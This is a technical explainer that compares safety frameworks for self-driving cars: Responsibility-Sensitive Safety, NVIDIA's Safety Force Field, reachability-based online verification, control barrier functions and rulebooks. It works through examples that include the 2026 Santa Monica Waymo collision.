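Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car that was not already speeding is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it meets two conditions. After the exposure time, when the pedestrian first becomes visible, the car must not accelerate and must brake until it stops or hits the pedestrian. Its average speed between exposure and collision must also be lower than the pedestrian's.

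The original 2017 version of the RSS paper turned the second condition into a speed at which a car can pass. Let *x* be the sideways distance between the car and the place where a child might appear. The child has to cover at least *x* to reach the car. In the same time the car covers at most its stopping distance, vρ + v²/(2a), where *a* now stands for the car's braking rate. If the stopping distance is no longer than *x*, any child who reaches the car while it is still moving must have been faster on average. Setting the two distances equal and solving for the speed gives

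v = a(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/a))

With braking at 6 metres per second squared and a response time of half a second, a car that passes 2 metres from the parked vehicles can drive at no more than about 2.7 metres per second (10 km/h). At 5 metres, the limit is about 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h). To pass at 30 km/h, the car would need about 10 metres of clearance, more than most residential streets have.

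The formula does not prevent every collision. If the car is travelling at 2.7 metres per second, 2 metres from the parked vehicles, and a child runs out at 10 km/h, the child reaches the car's path after 0.72 seconds. By then the car has braked for only 0.22 seconds, and it hits the child at about 1.4 metres per second (5 km/h). RSS clears the car solely because its average speed was lower than the child's, as it covered 1.8 metres in the time the child covered 2.

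The comparison makes some sense because a car cleared of blame under RSS cannot hit a person at more than that person's average running speed. The car never accelerates, so its speed at impact cannot exceed its own average, which is below the child's. But the comparison also makes the car easier to clear when the child runs faster, which is odd for a safety rule.

The October 2018 version replaced the comparison with the speed limits for hidden road users, and it lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly cut in. How well a child is protected then depends on the limits set for that street. *RSS Explained* says that drivers near a school should expect people to step into the road, but it gives no figure.

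### Careful or merely blameless

Critics of RSS object that a car can be blameless under its rules and still careless. The engineer Philip Koopman, who worked on the corrected following-distance formula, and the law professor William Widen argue that an automated driver should owe the same duty of care as a human driver. They would judge each crash by whether a reasonable, attentive person would have done better. Such a person looks for hazards before any distance becomes unsafe. For example, a careful driver slows down when a ball rolls out between two parked cars because a child may follow it, but the ball does not change how RSS responds unless someone has written it into the parameters.

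In a 2017 article, Shashua replied to an early form of this complaint, that RSS existed to shield manufacturers from liability. Shashua called this a misunderstanding and agreed that human judgement includes avoiding accidents, not just blame. The article said that critics of the model should find a crash where its assignment of blame conflicts with common sense. Mobileye had found none among the 37 crash types in the regulator's catalogue, which cover 99.4% of crashes.

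This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The catalogue describes how crashes begin, for example with a vehicle changing lanes, but gives little information about how fast a careful driver would have been going. Mobileye also made the comparison itself, left out crashes involving only one road user, and described a case in which its model does not blame a driver who runs a red light, though most people would.

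Mobileye has since moved towards its critics. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a crash record at least as good as human drivers' is necessary but not sufficient, because the human average includes people who are drunk or texting and because society also expects drivers to avoid reckless behaviour. They add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk, and want each company to be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen would instead draw that line using the standard that courts apply to everyone else.

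### Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed "at a rapid pace" between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), braked and struck her near its right front headlight, so she had almost made it across. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

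Waymo defends the car's performance by pointing to its braking. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. In the company's model, which Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reported, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the impact at 14 mph would have carried more than five times as much energy. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

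Waymo writes its own driving software, but the crash is still a good test of the RSS definitions. With the parameters used above, the 2017 formula allows 17 mph only with about 8.6 metres of clearance, and the girl came from the next lane, which is closer than that. The car would still not be responsible if her average speed, from the moment she came into view, was higher than the car's. If the car braked steadily from 17 mph to 6 mph, it averaged about 5 metres per second, or more if there was any delay before braking. That is close to a flat-out sprint for a nine-year-old, so the car would probably have counted as responsible. Under the 2018 version, responsibility depends on how fast a car outside a school should expect a hidden child to run.

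In the notice that opened its investigation, NHTSA (2026) asked whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the drop-off hour and the presence of other young pedestrians. This question is much closer to the duty of care. Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not address it, because the comparison starts when the girl appears and assumes the human is also driving at 17 mph.

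Going by Waymo's own figures, a slightly lower speed would probably have been enough for the car to stop in time. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph could have stopped completely in the same distance from 15.9 mph, the square root of 17² − 6². At 15 mph, with the same reaction time and braking, the car would have stopped before it reached her.

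The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. It may have been, but it had just turned out of a junction, and gentle acceleration of about 0.8 metres per second squared would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the second or so between leaving the slower zone and starting to brake. It could therefore have obeyed both limits.

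## Claimed sets and safety potential in NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The central test in NVIDIA's Safety Force Field (SFF) is whether every road user could still brake to a stop without any two needing the same piece of road at the same moment. This test is based on geometry, whereas RSS bases its guarantee on responsibility and so has to determine who had priority and who cut in on whom.

Nistér and colleagues introduce the idea with cars that can only move forwards or backwards. They leave the precise mathematics to a companion paper, but the same team's patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019), also sets out the equations.

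### Walls, oncoming cars and followers

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second. Its safety procedure is to brake firmly until it stops, which takes 40 metres at 5 metres per second squared. SFF places no limit on the car until it is 40 metres from the wall, and then requires it to brake.

Nistér and colleagues graph this with position on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical. The wall never moves, so it appears as a vertical band. The braking car appears as a strip that slants until the car stops, then becomes vertical. If two shapes overlap, the objects are in the same place at the same time, so they collide.

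No car brakes at exactly one rate, so SFF uses a band of braking rates. The lower edge is the least braking the safety procedure permits, and the upper edge is the hardest the car can physically manage. In an example from the patent application, a car at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) stops in four seconds at the lower edge and three at the upper, which gives stopping distances of 54 and 40 metres. The claimed set contains every position and time the car could occupy while braking at any rate within the band.

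Two cars approaching each other, both at 60 mph, each need 54 metres to stop at the gentler braking rate. When they are about 107 metres apart, their claimed sets touch and both must brake. At any greater distance, neither has an obligation.

When one car follows another, the leader may brake as hard as the upper limit on braking allows. The follower must start its safety procedure before the front of its claimed set reaches the back of the leader's. If both are travelling at 60 mph, this happens at a gap of 13 metres, which is the difference between their stopping distances under gentle and hard braking. This is the RSS following distance with a response time of zero.

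But SFF compares the cars at every moment until they stop, so it would also detect collisions partway through braking, which Koopman and colleagues found the RSS formula can miss.

In all these cases, each road user must do at least as well as its safety procedure whenever claimed sets are about to overlap or already overlap. The leader can satisfy this rule without braking, because braking would push its claimed set back into the follower's. Driving on at the same speed is therefore better than the safety procedure.

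### Adding steering

On a real road, the claimed set is a volume with two dimensions of ground and one of time, and it gets longer as the car goes faster. The safety procedure now also steers to end any sideways drift. On a motorway, a car halfway through a lane change would line up with the lane and brake. In places without clear lanes, such as car parks, the procedure can be to drive straight ahead or to keep the steering wheel where it is.

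The rest of the calculation stays the same whichever procedure the designers choose. For a pedestrian who is not paying attention, the "safety procedure" can even be to run in any direction as fast as possible. The claimed set is then a cone that widens with time, and safety depends on the limit on how fast people can run.

### The safety potential

Once claimed sets overlap, SFF uses the safety potential, *P*, to tell better actions from worse ones. *P* is a number that depends on the positions, directions and speeds of two road users. Nister and colleagues require *P* never to be negative, to be positive whenever the claimed sets overlap, and not to rise while both road users carry out their safety procedures.

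One practical version of *P* adds up the braking time each car still needs when they collide. Suppose two oncoming cars are 60 metres apart, each travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared. Each needs four seconds to stop, but they meet after two, so the potential is 2 + 2 = 4. Each car is still travelling at 10 metres per second at impact, which is the two remaining seconds multiplied by the braking rate, so a higher potential generally means a harder crash. If the cars were 80 metres apart, they would stop just in time and the potential would be zero.

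The safety force field itself is the gradient of *P* with a minus sign. For car 1 in state x₁ it is −∂P/∂x₁, and it points in the direction in which a change of state reduces the danger fastest. As both cars move, the chain rule of calculus splits the change in *P* into two terms:

dP/dt = (∂P/∂x₁)·(dx₁/dt) + (∂P/∂x₂)·(dx₂/dt)

Car 1 controls its own motion, dx₁/dt, and car 2 controls dx₂/dt, so each can limit its own term without predicting the other's motion. SFF accepts a command for car 1 if the command makes the first term no larger than the safety procedure would. If the safety procedure is a band, SFF compares the command with the option in the band that makes the term largest.

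### Why nobody collides

If two cars' claimed sets do not overlap at the start, *P* starts at zero. When both cars obey the rule, neither term in *P*'s rate of change is larger than the safety procedure would make it, and under the safety procedures the two terms add up to zero or less. *P* therefore cannot rise, and because it cannot be negative, it stays at zero and the claimed sets never overlap. The first slice of each claimed set is the ground the car occupies now, so the cars never touch.

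The calculus requires *P* to be smooth, but claimed sets begin to overlap abruptly. Nister and colleagues therefore round *P* off so that it starts to rise just before the sets meet.

The proof also requires that claimed sets not grow during the safety procedure. If a car stays within its braking band and recalculates a second later, the new set must fit inside the old one. Steady braking on a dry road meets this condition. If the car then reaches a patch of ice, it needs more road than it had claimed, and it may hit another car even though both drivers braked on time.

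*Safety Force Field Interface*, NVIDIA's developer documentation, lists an option that makes claimed sets grow over time to allow for uncertainty and reaction time. This option is compatible with the condition if the car follows its procedure accurately, because the growth depends on how far ahead in time each slice of the set is. The slice for three seconds ahead is wider than the slice for one second ahead. A second later, that three-second slice is only two seconds ahead and has shrunk, so the new set still fits inside the old one.

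The remaining premises are about real-world conditions. Ng lists two of them in *DRIVE Labs*, an NVIDIA engineering post: all road users comply, and the car's perception and controls work within their expected design margins.

### Vetoing and correcting a command

SFF vetoes and corrects unsafe commands, whether they come from software or, as Ng notes, from a human driver. The control constraint image is a grid of possible commands, with steering on the horizontal axis and acceleration or braking on the vertical axis. Acceptable commands appear in white or green and unacceptable ones in red.

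For every road user whose claimed set overlaps the ego vehicle's, SFF rules out part of the grid. If a car on the right cuts in, the commands for steering right or accelerating turn red, while braking and steering left remain available. If there is also a car on the left, the only option may be the safety procedure, which is to brake hard and follow the road. SFF always allows this procedure, so the grid never turns completely red.

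If the planner's command lies in the red area, the software chooses a nearby acceptable one. Nister and colleagues suggest leaving a margin between the chosen command and the red area. When the claimed sets no longer overlap, control returns to the planner.

By default, the version that NVIDIA supplies to developers only brakes. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Actuation Workflow*, steering has a default weight of zero, and developers who want the car to swerve can start with a value between 0.1 and 0.5.

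### The same scenes under RSS

Nistér and colleagues criticise models that test distances along and across the road separately. Their main example is a lane change in a traffic jam, in which the ego vehicle edges diagonally into the next lane, with its nose in front of another car and its tail still beside that car. The tail makes the two cars overlap along the road, and the nose makes them overlap across it. Under RSS the situation is dangerous, and the ego vehicle must stop moving sideways, even if there is clear space between the cars. Different RSS parameters would not help, because the distances along and across the road are both already zero.

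SFF allows the manoeuvre because claimed sets are short at low speed. A car travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 40 centimetres. The ego vehicle can continue until the claimed sets touch, which gives the other driver time to make room. Ng notes that this joint check takes more computing power than two separate ones, and NVIDIA runs it on graphics processors.

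SFF can be too permissive where roads cross, because it leaves right of way to a higher layer of software. Suppose the ego vehicle waits in a side road while a car approaches on the main road at 15 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. SFF alone would let the ego vehicle pull out when the other car is just over 28 metres away, which is that car's braking distance. RSS, with the parameters used earlier, requires 42 metres.

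The higher layer has to prevent this. NVIDIA defines yielding as driving in a way that never triggers an SFF constraint on the other road user, with enough margin to make that obvious. Nistér and colleagues concede that yielding is harder to define precisely than collision avoidance. For example, a car may turn onto a main road with plenty of room but then encounter a stationary vehicle, forcing the traffic behind to brake. At some point responsibility passes to the drivers behind, but the definition does not specify when.

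The separation from traffic law is also incomplete. In the patent application, the software assumes that a building may hide a car approaching from the side, but it may drop that assumption if the ego vehicle has a green light. A misread light could then remove a hidden car from the collision check, and NVIDIA wanted to avoid this kind of dependence.

The RSS formula includes reaction time, but NVIDIA leaves it to whoever builds the car. Nistér and colleagues want a standard that outside observers can check, so it should specify when a car must be braking. A car with slow electronics then has to send the command earlier. For two cars at 25 metres per second, with the braking rates from the RSS worked example, the SFF distance without a reaction delay is 39.1 metres, compared with 61.6 under RSS. A follower with a half-second delay covers 12.5 metres before it brakes, which raises the SFF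 distance to 51.6 metres.

The remaining ten metres come from the RSS assumption that the follower accelerates during the delay. Nister and colleagues point out that a car knows which commands it has already sent, so it has to assume the worst only about other people. Designers still have to work out how fast their cameras and software must run, and *Zhuyi* (2022), a study of this problem, notes that neither model gives much guidance on it.

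The models also differ on swerving. RSS requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. SFF may allow a swerve but never requires one, because the safety procedure is always acceptable. Nistér and colleagues distrust improvised manoeuvres, which can endanger other road users.

SFF is more tolerant than RSS of helpful departures from the standard response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle's departure from the proper response benefits someone else. SFF allows a departure if it reduces the danger at least as much as the safety procedure would.

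### Did NVIDIA copy RSS?

In March 2019 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced SFF as a "first-of-its-kind" safety model. On 25 March Mobileye published Shashua's *Innovation Requires Originality*, which called SFF "simply an inferior version of RSS dressed in green and black". The article matched the two models term by term, for example pairing RSS's proper response with SFF's safety procedure and RSS's danger threshold with SFF's "critical moment". It also said that NVIDIA had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety and had then backed out.

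Huang replied the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. Baumer (2019) reported in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* that Huang expressed great respect for Shashua but said "he is wrong in this matter". Huang accepted that both companies use mathematics to keep cars from causing accidents, but said their methods differ and the industry should encourage new ideas.

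RSS and SFF both rely on a minimum braking rate for the car behind and a maximum for the car in front, and they give the same basic following distance if reaction time is zero. These similarities are ordinary physics, and other items on Mobileye's list of shared concepts match less well. The list includes reaction time, which NVIDIA deliberately keeps out of the constraint, and a duty to avoid an accident whenever possible, which SFF does not impose. RSS also does not use a safety potential, as SFF does.

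Mobileye published its RSS paper first, in August 2017. The earliest filing behind NVIDIA's patent application dates from 2 February 2018. If that filing already contained the core of SFF, the design existed within six months of the RSS paper, but the date does not show whether NVIDIA's engineers had read the paper. The introduction to SFF cites only NVIDIA's own mathematical paper.

Mobileye's more substantial criticism was that NVIDIA had not specified the safety procedure, apart from one example that Mobileye considered too simple to be useful. NVIDIA's developer software does specify it. By default, the car holds its current steering angle and stops, but developers can instead make it brake in a straight line or line up with the road.

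The choice determines the claimed set. If a car takes a bend with a radius of 300 metres at 25 metres per second and can brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, the straight-line option gives it a claimed set that ends about 3.7 metres outside its path, roughly the width of a lane. That set may overlap the claimed set of a car in the next lane that is in no danger.

The software also considers only obstacles within 120 metres, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow*. At the same braking rate, two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 30 metres per second, need 134 metres between them to stop, so the software in each car would consider the other too late.

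### When somebody breaks the rule

If one driver ignores the rule, the proof no longer rules out a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow RSS exactly at all times, and the same objection applies to SFF. Even in NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, a demonstration program, only the ego vehicle corrects its commands.

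Nister and colleagues define the fault interval as the unbroken period before a crash during which the safety potential is positive. Road users are at fault if, during that interval, their own actions raised the potential or they were in an unreasonable state, such as driving far too fast.

Which car counts as raising the potential depends on how the designers define it. Suppose they define it as the sum of the cars' remaining braking times when they meet. Two oncoming cars are 60 metres apart and both brake at 5 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle from 25 metres per second and the other car from 15. They meet after two seconds, when the ego vehicle needs three more seconds to stop and the other car needs one, so the potential is 4. It stays at 4 while both keep braking, as the proof requires. But the chain rule gives the ego vehicle a contribution of +0.5 per second and the other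 car −0.5, so by this measure the ego vehicle is increasing the danger even while it carries out its safety procedure perfectly.

Nister and colleagues mention a stricter requirement that neither road user's safety procedure may raise the potential on its own, which would exclude this version of the potential. The proof that nobody collides if everybody complies doesn't need this requirement, but the guarantee that an individual car will never add to the danger does.

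*Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in the online Criticality Metrics catalogue of traffic-risk measures, also concludes that the measure's validity depends greatly on how designers define the potential, and adds that no empirical analysis is available.

The proof also doesn't show how often SFF would brake unnecessarily. *Safety Forcefield Verification*, a poster from Vorbach's internship at NVIDIA, describes a test for this. When SFF detects danger in a simulation, the program waits a set time before it starts the safety procedure. It then rewinds, starts the procedure earlier, and compares the two runs for false alarms. The poster gives no numerical results. NVIDIA's developer software also counts the frames in which SFF changed a command, so engineers can track false alarms.

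### An independent version in simulation

NVIDIA's source code is not public, so outside researchers have rarely tested SFF. Suk, Kim and colleagues rebuilt SFF for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator* (2022).

Suk and colleagues' version drives the car itself, whereas NVIDIA's checks a planner. They argue that a separate safety layer acts abruptly if the planner above it is crude. They trained a neural network to predict the claimed sets from the vehicles' states and an overhead map, and they measured the safety potential as the area where the sets overlap. The car adjusts its speed according to the potential and steers along the centre of its lane.

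They tested it in a small simulated town with nine crossroads and 50 other vehicles, and compared it with an RSS implementation and CARLA's autopilot. At higher aggression levels, the other vehicles more often ignored traffic lights or their surroundings when changing lanes. Each run ended after 5,000 time steps or when the test car was in a collision. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Aggression of other vehicles | Arrivals: SFF | Arrivals: RSS | Arrivals: autopilot | Accident-free steps: SFF | Accident-free steps: RSS | Accident-free steps: autopilot |
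|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 2,495 | 2,115 | 1,690 |
| Low | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 2,287 | 2,427 | 1,506 |
| Intermediate | 1.24 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 2,050 | 2,173 | 1,436 |
| High | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1,886 | 2,594 | 1,332 |

The SFF car reached two to five times as many destinations as the RSS car, but the RSS car went longer without an accident whenever the other vehicles behaved aggressively. This looks like the usual trade-off between permissiveness and caution. However, the RSS car did better in the most aggressive traffic than in the calmest, which suggests that results from 50 runs still vary a lot by chance.

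No policy came close to avoiding collisions. An average of about 2,500 steps out of 5,000 means that at least about half the runs ended in a crash. The results do not refute NVIDIA's proof, because the aggressive vehicles broke its rules and the claimed sets came from a neural network's predictions instead of a fixed safety procedure. They also include every collision, regardless of who caused it, so they do not test the narrower claim that the car will not contribute to an unsafe situation.

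## Reachable sets, barrier functions and ranked rules as other boundaries

RSS and the Safety Force Field both start from a response chosen in advance, usually braking in lane, and calculate how much room that response needs. Online verification, which Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed mostly at the Technical University of Munich, plans a new escape manoeuvre for each situation. The car may continue with its plan only while such a manoeuvre exists.

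### An escape from every legal movement

A road user's reachable set is every state it could get to by a given time with any combination of steering, accelerating and braking. Its occupancy is the ground those states cover. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, counted a plan as safe if the automated car's occupancy, widened for sensor noise and disturbances, never overlapped any other road user's. They tried this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

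If a car can accelerate or brake at 5 metres per second squared, its possible positions span 5 metres after one second and 45 metres after three, and within a few seconds occupancies can block the whole road. To avoid this, Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, count only the movements that traffic law permits. They assume that other drivers have a maximum acceleration, do not reverse in their lane, stop accelerating at a set speed and change only into lanes that run in the same direction. If a driver breaks one of these assumptions, the software drops that assumption for that driver only.

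They also verify only the beginning of each plan. The planner may look many seconds ahead and assume that everyone else does the most likely thing. The safety layer sits between the planner and the controller and repeats these steps in every planning cycle:

1. Predict the legal occupancy of every other road user.
2. Find the latest point on the intended path from which the car can still escape.
3. Plan a fail-safe trajectory from that point, such as braking or swerving onto the shoulder.
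4. Release the plan if the first part of the intended path and the fail-safe trajectory both stay clear of all the occupancies.

If no new plan passes, the car follows the last one that did, including its escape maneuver. That plan is still safe because the earlier check covered everything other road users could legally do. The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, and from then on it always follows a verified plan. A copy of the plan in a separate memory lets the car complete its escape maneuver even if the computer running the safety layer fails.

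The escape must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff accept a state if the car has enough room either to brake behind the vehicle ahead or to swerve into a free lane. With the limits from their road tests, a car travelling at 12.5 metres per second needs about 23 metres to stop behind a stationary obstacle but only 15 to move over by a full lane, so swerving can start later than braking.

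They ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, a malicious planner chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and drove towards a foam dummy car. The safety layer stopped the BMW directly in front of the dummy. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) used critical scenes from recorded city traffic and a planner that did not account for other road users. The car still executed only safe trajectories.

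To find out how often the layer would interfere, Pek and Althoff recorded human drivers on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and checked their actions afterwards. In the worst of four drives, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. Of these, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms, which add up to about 12 seconds of the 23-minute drive. The prediction did not yet include right of way, which caused 33 of them.

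In the TUM press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff reported that the module does not reduce driving performance. This is a slight overstatement, because the longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have cut the car's speed by 30%. At the average speed of these drives, that means braking at about 2 metres per second squared.

Gentler escapes would be more comfortable, but they take longer, so the layer must predict further ahead and the occupancies grow. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this trade-off and uses a fail-safe deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. With a longer horizon, the layer would reject more plans.

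The resulting guarantee, called legal safety, is that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic law. Legal safety has the same weakness that Pek and Althoff criticize in RSS, which they say cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other people follow common-sense rules. When a driver does something illegal, the software drops the broken assumption from its next prediction, but it checked the current escape plan against a prediction made under that assumption. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) sensibly treats the two assumptions as similar.

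### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function avoids computing reachable sets. It reduces the boundary to one number, *h*, which the software calculates from the current state. The state is safe if *h* is zero or more. For a car approaching a wall at distance D and speed v, with brakes that can manage a rate *b*, a suitable choice is

h = D − v²/(2b)

which is the room left over after a full stop. The filter then requires

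dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. (The general form allows any increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero.) The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If *h* starts positive, it therefore stays positive.

For the wall, the condition requires braking at a rate of at least *b*(1 − γ*h*/*v*). If the car travels at 20 metres per second, *b* is 5 metres per second squared and γ is 1 per second, the filter requires no braking until the car is 60 metres from the wall. If the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared at 50 metres and at the full 5 at 40 metres. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain that earlier versions did not let *h* decrease anywhere. That is the same as setting γ to zero, which would make the car brake fully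 at any distance from the wall.

The filter changes the planner's command as little as possible. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u − u_planner‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here *u* is the command that goes to the vehicle. If the planner commands a constant speed 50 metres from the wall, the nearest permitted command is to brake at 2.5. If the planner is already braking at 3, the filter changes nothing. With steering included, a straight line separates the permitted commands from the forbidden ones, and the filter picks the permitted command nearest to the planner's. Finding it is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly.

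Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) applied control barrier functions to simulated cruise control and lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. They made the safe distance a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed a soft one, so the controller departs from that speed when the two conflict.

Finding a good *h* is the difficult part. If the designers pick one carelessly, the condition may require harder braking than the car can achieve. The 2019 paper avoids this by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, calculating where it would take the car from its current state, and setting *h* to the smallest clearance along the way. The evasive manoeuvre then always satisfies the condition, much as the safety procedure is always available in SFF. With firm braking as the manoeuvre, this method gives the formula for the wall.

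The proof also depends on the model of the vehicle. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, put a barrier filter on a heavy truck without a trailer and had it follow a recorded car that braked hard. The truck kept its distance in simulation but repeatedly came too close on the test track, because its brakes lagged behind the commands and its actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to 4 metres per second squared. They added a safety term to the condition, sized for errors of up to 4.5 metres per second squared, rather than modelling the brakes in detail. The truck then kept its distance in the experiments too, but the theorem is weaker because it allows *h* to fall below zero by a limited amount.

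A filter that changes the planner's command as little as possible can also leave a robot stuck. If the robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the permitted command closest to "drive forwards" may be to stand still, and the robot stays there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem.

### Rules that give way to other rules

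Online verification gives no way to choose between bad outcomes once every path leads to a collision. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), from the self-driving company nuTonomy, starts from that case. Its method treats no situation as infeasible, because a car has to do something even when all its options are terrible.

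In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rulebook also ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If the collision rule ranks above the rules on lane markings and travel time, the car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash, but no amount of saved time justifies a crash. With this ranking, there is no need to choose a weight for crashes in a cost function.

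The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered. Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can later rank such a pair, or add a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any preference the rulebook already sets. A country could therefore add its own rules to an international rulebook.

In a planning experiment by Censi and colleagues, the ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. It could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so a collision was unavoidable. With a single collision rule, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to slow down and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. They then split the rule in two, giving higher priority to avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault than to avoiding those that others cause. With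 this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second rulebook keeps the car blameless but makes the crash harder, and a reader may well prefer the first.

The split captures RSS's preference for blameless accidents. It does not "fully capture" the concept of RSS, as Censi and colleagues claim it does, because RSS also contains distances and required responses that prevent accidents, and a ranking has neither. A rulebook only selects the best available outcome, according to a prediction of what everybody else will do. It also takes a lot of work to write. nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

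### One cut-in, four boundaries

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second on a motorway when a car at the same speed moves into its lane 30 metres ahead. As in the RSS worked example, the ego vehicle normally brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the other car may brake at 8.

| Boundary | What the software computes | When it acts | Result in this scene |
|---|---|---|---|
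| RSS | Safe distances along and across the road | When both distances are too short | Brakes once the other car is in front, because the gap should be 61.6 m |
| Online verification | All legal movements of the other car and an escape from them | At the last point where an escape exists | Drives on if the shoulder is free |
| Barrier function | *h*, here the gap minus two seconds of travel, and the smallest correction | When *h* would fall too fast | *h* jumps to −20 m, and the car brakes at 1 or 5 m/s², depending on γ |
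| Rulebook | Violation scores for each candidate path | Every time the planner chooses a path | Slows down if clearance ranks above comfort |

Online verification can act before another car has moved. With the reaction time from the BMW tests, the ego vehicle needs about 47 metres to be safe by braking alone, but only about 6 metres if it can swerve. Without a free shoulder to swerve onto, the layer would prevent it from staying 30 metres behind a car in the next lane, because that car might legally change lanes. This would rule out most driving on a crowded motorway. Pek and Althoff avoid the problem by treating a driver who cuts off the ego vehicle as breaking the law, which leaves close cut-ins outside the guarantee.

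Under RSS, the other driver is at fault, but the ego vehicle must still avoid a crash if it can. If the other car now brakes at 8 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² is not enough. The ego vehicle needs 51.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² after the half-second response, and it has 69.1 metres.

The barrier filter also starts outside its safe set, because the cut-in makes *h* jump and the proof covers only gradual changes. The theory guarantees that *h* will climb back towards zero, but does not rule out a crash before it gets there. With γ at 0.1 per second, the filter first brakes at only 1 metre per second squared. If the other car brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle hits it at about 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h), even with perfect brakes. With γ at 0.5, the ego vehicle has practically stopped by the time it reaches the other car.

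Under the rulebook, the planner handles the cut-in as it does every other step, by comparing slowing down with keeping its speed. The result depends on whether it predicts that the other car will brake.

A boundary between safe and unsafe states makes a safety proof possible, because it is enough to show that the car never crosses it. A ranking of rules gives no such proof but applies in every state, safe or unsafe. Designers can use both, with a hard boundary for normal driving and a ranking for when another road user has forced the car across it. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) uses RSS distances both to limit the planned path and to set the size of a repulsive field around each vehicle, which penalizes paths more the closer they come to it.

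### Boundaries learned from data

Engineers can write down *h* for a car and a wall, but doing so for a junction full of cyclists is much harder. One alternative is to train a neural network to output *h* from examples of safe and unsafe states. However, the theorem requires the condition on *h* to hold at every state in the safe set, and training tests it only at the sampled ones. Between samples, the network may output a positive margin when the car can no longer stop. To restore the proof, engineers have to verify the trained network over the whole set, which becomes harder as the number of road users grows.

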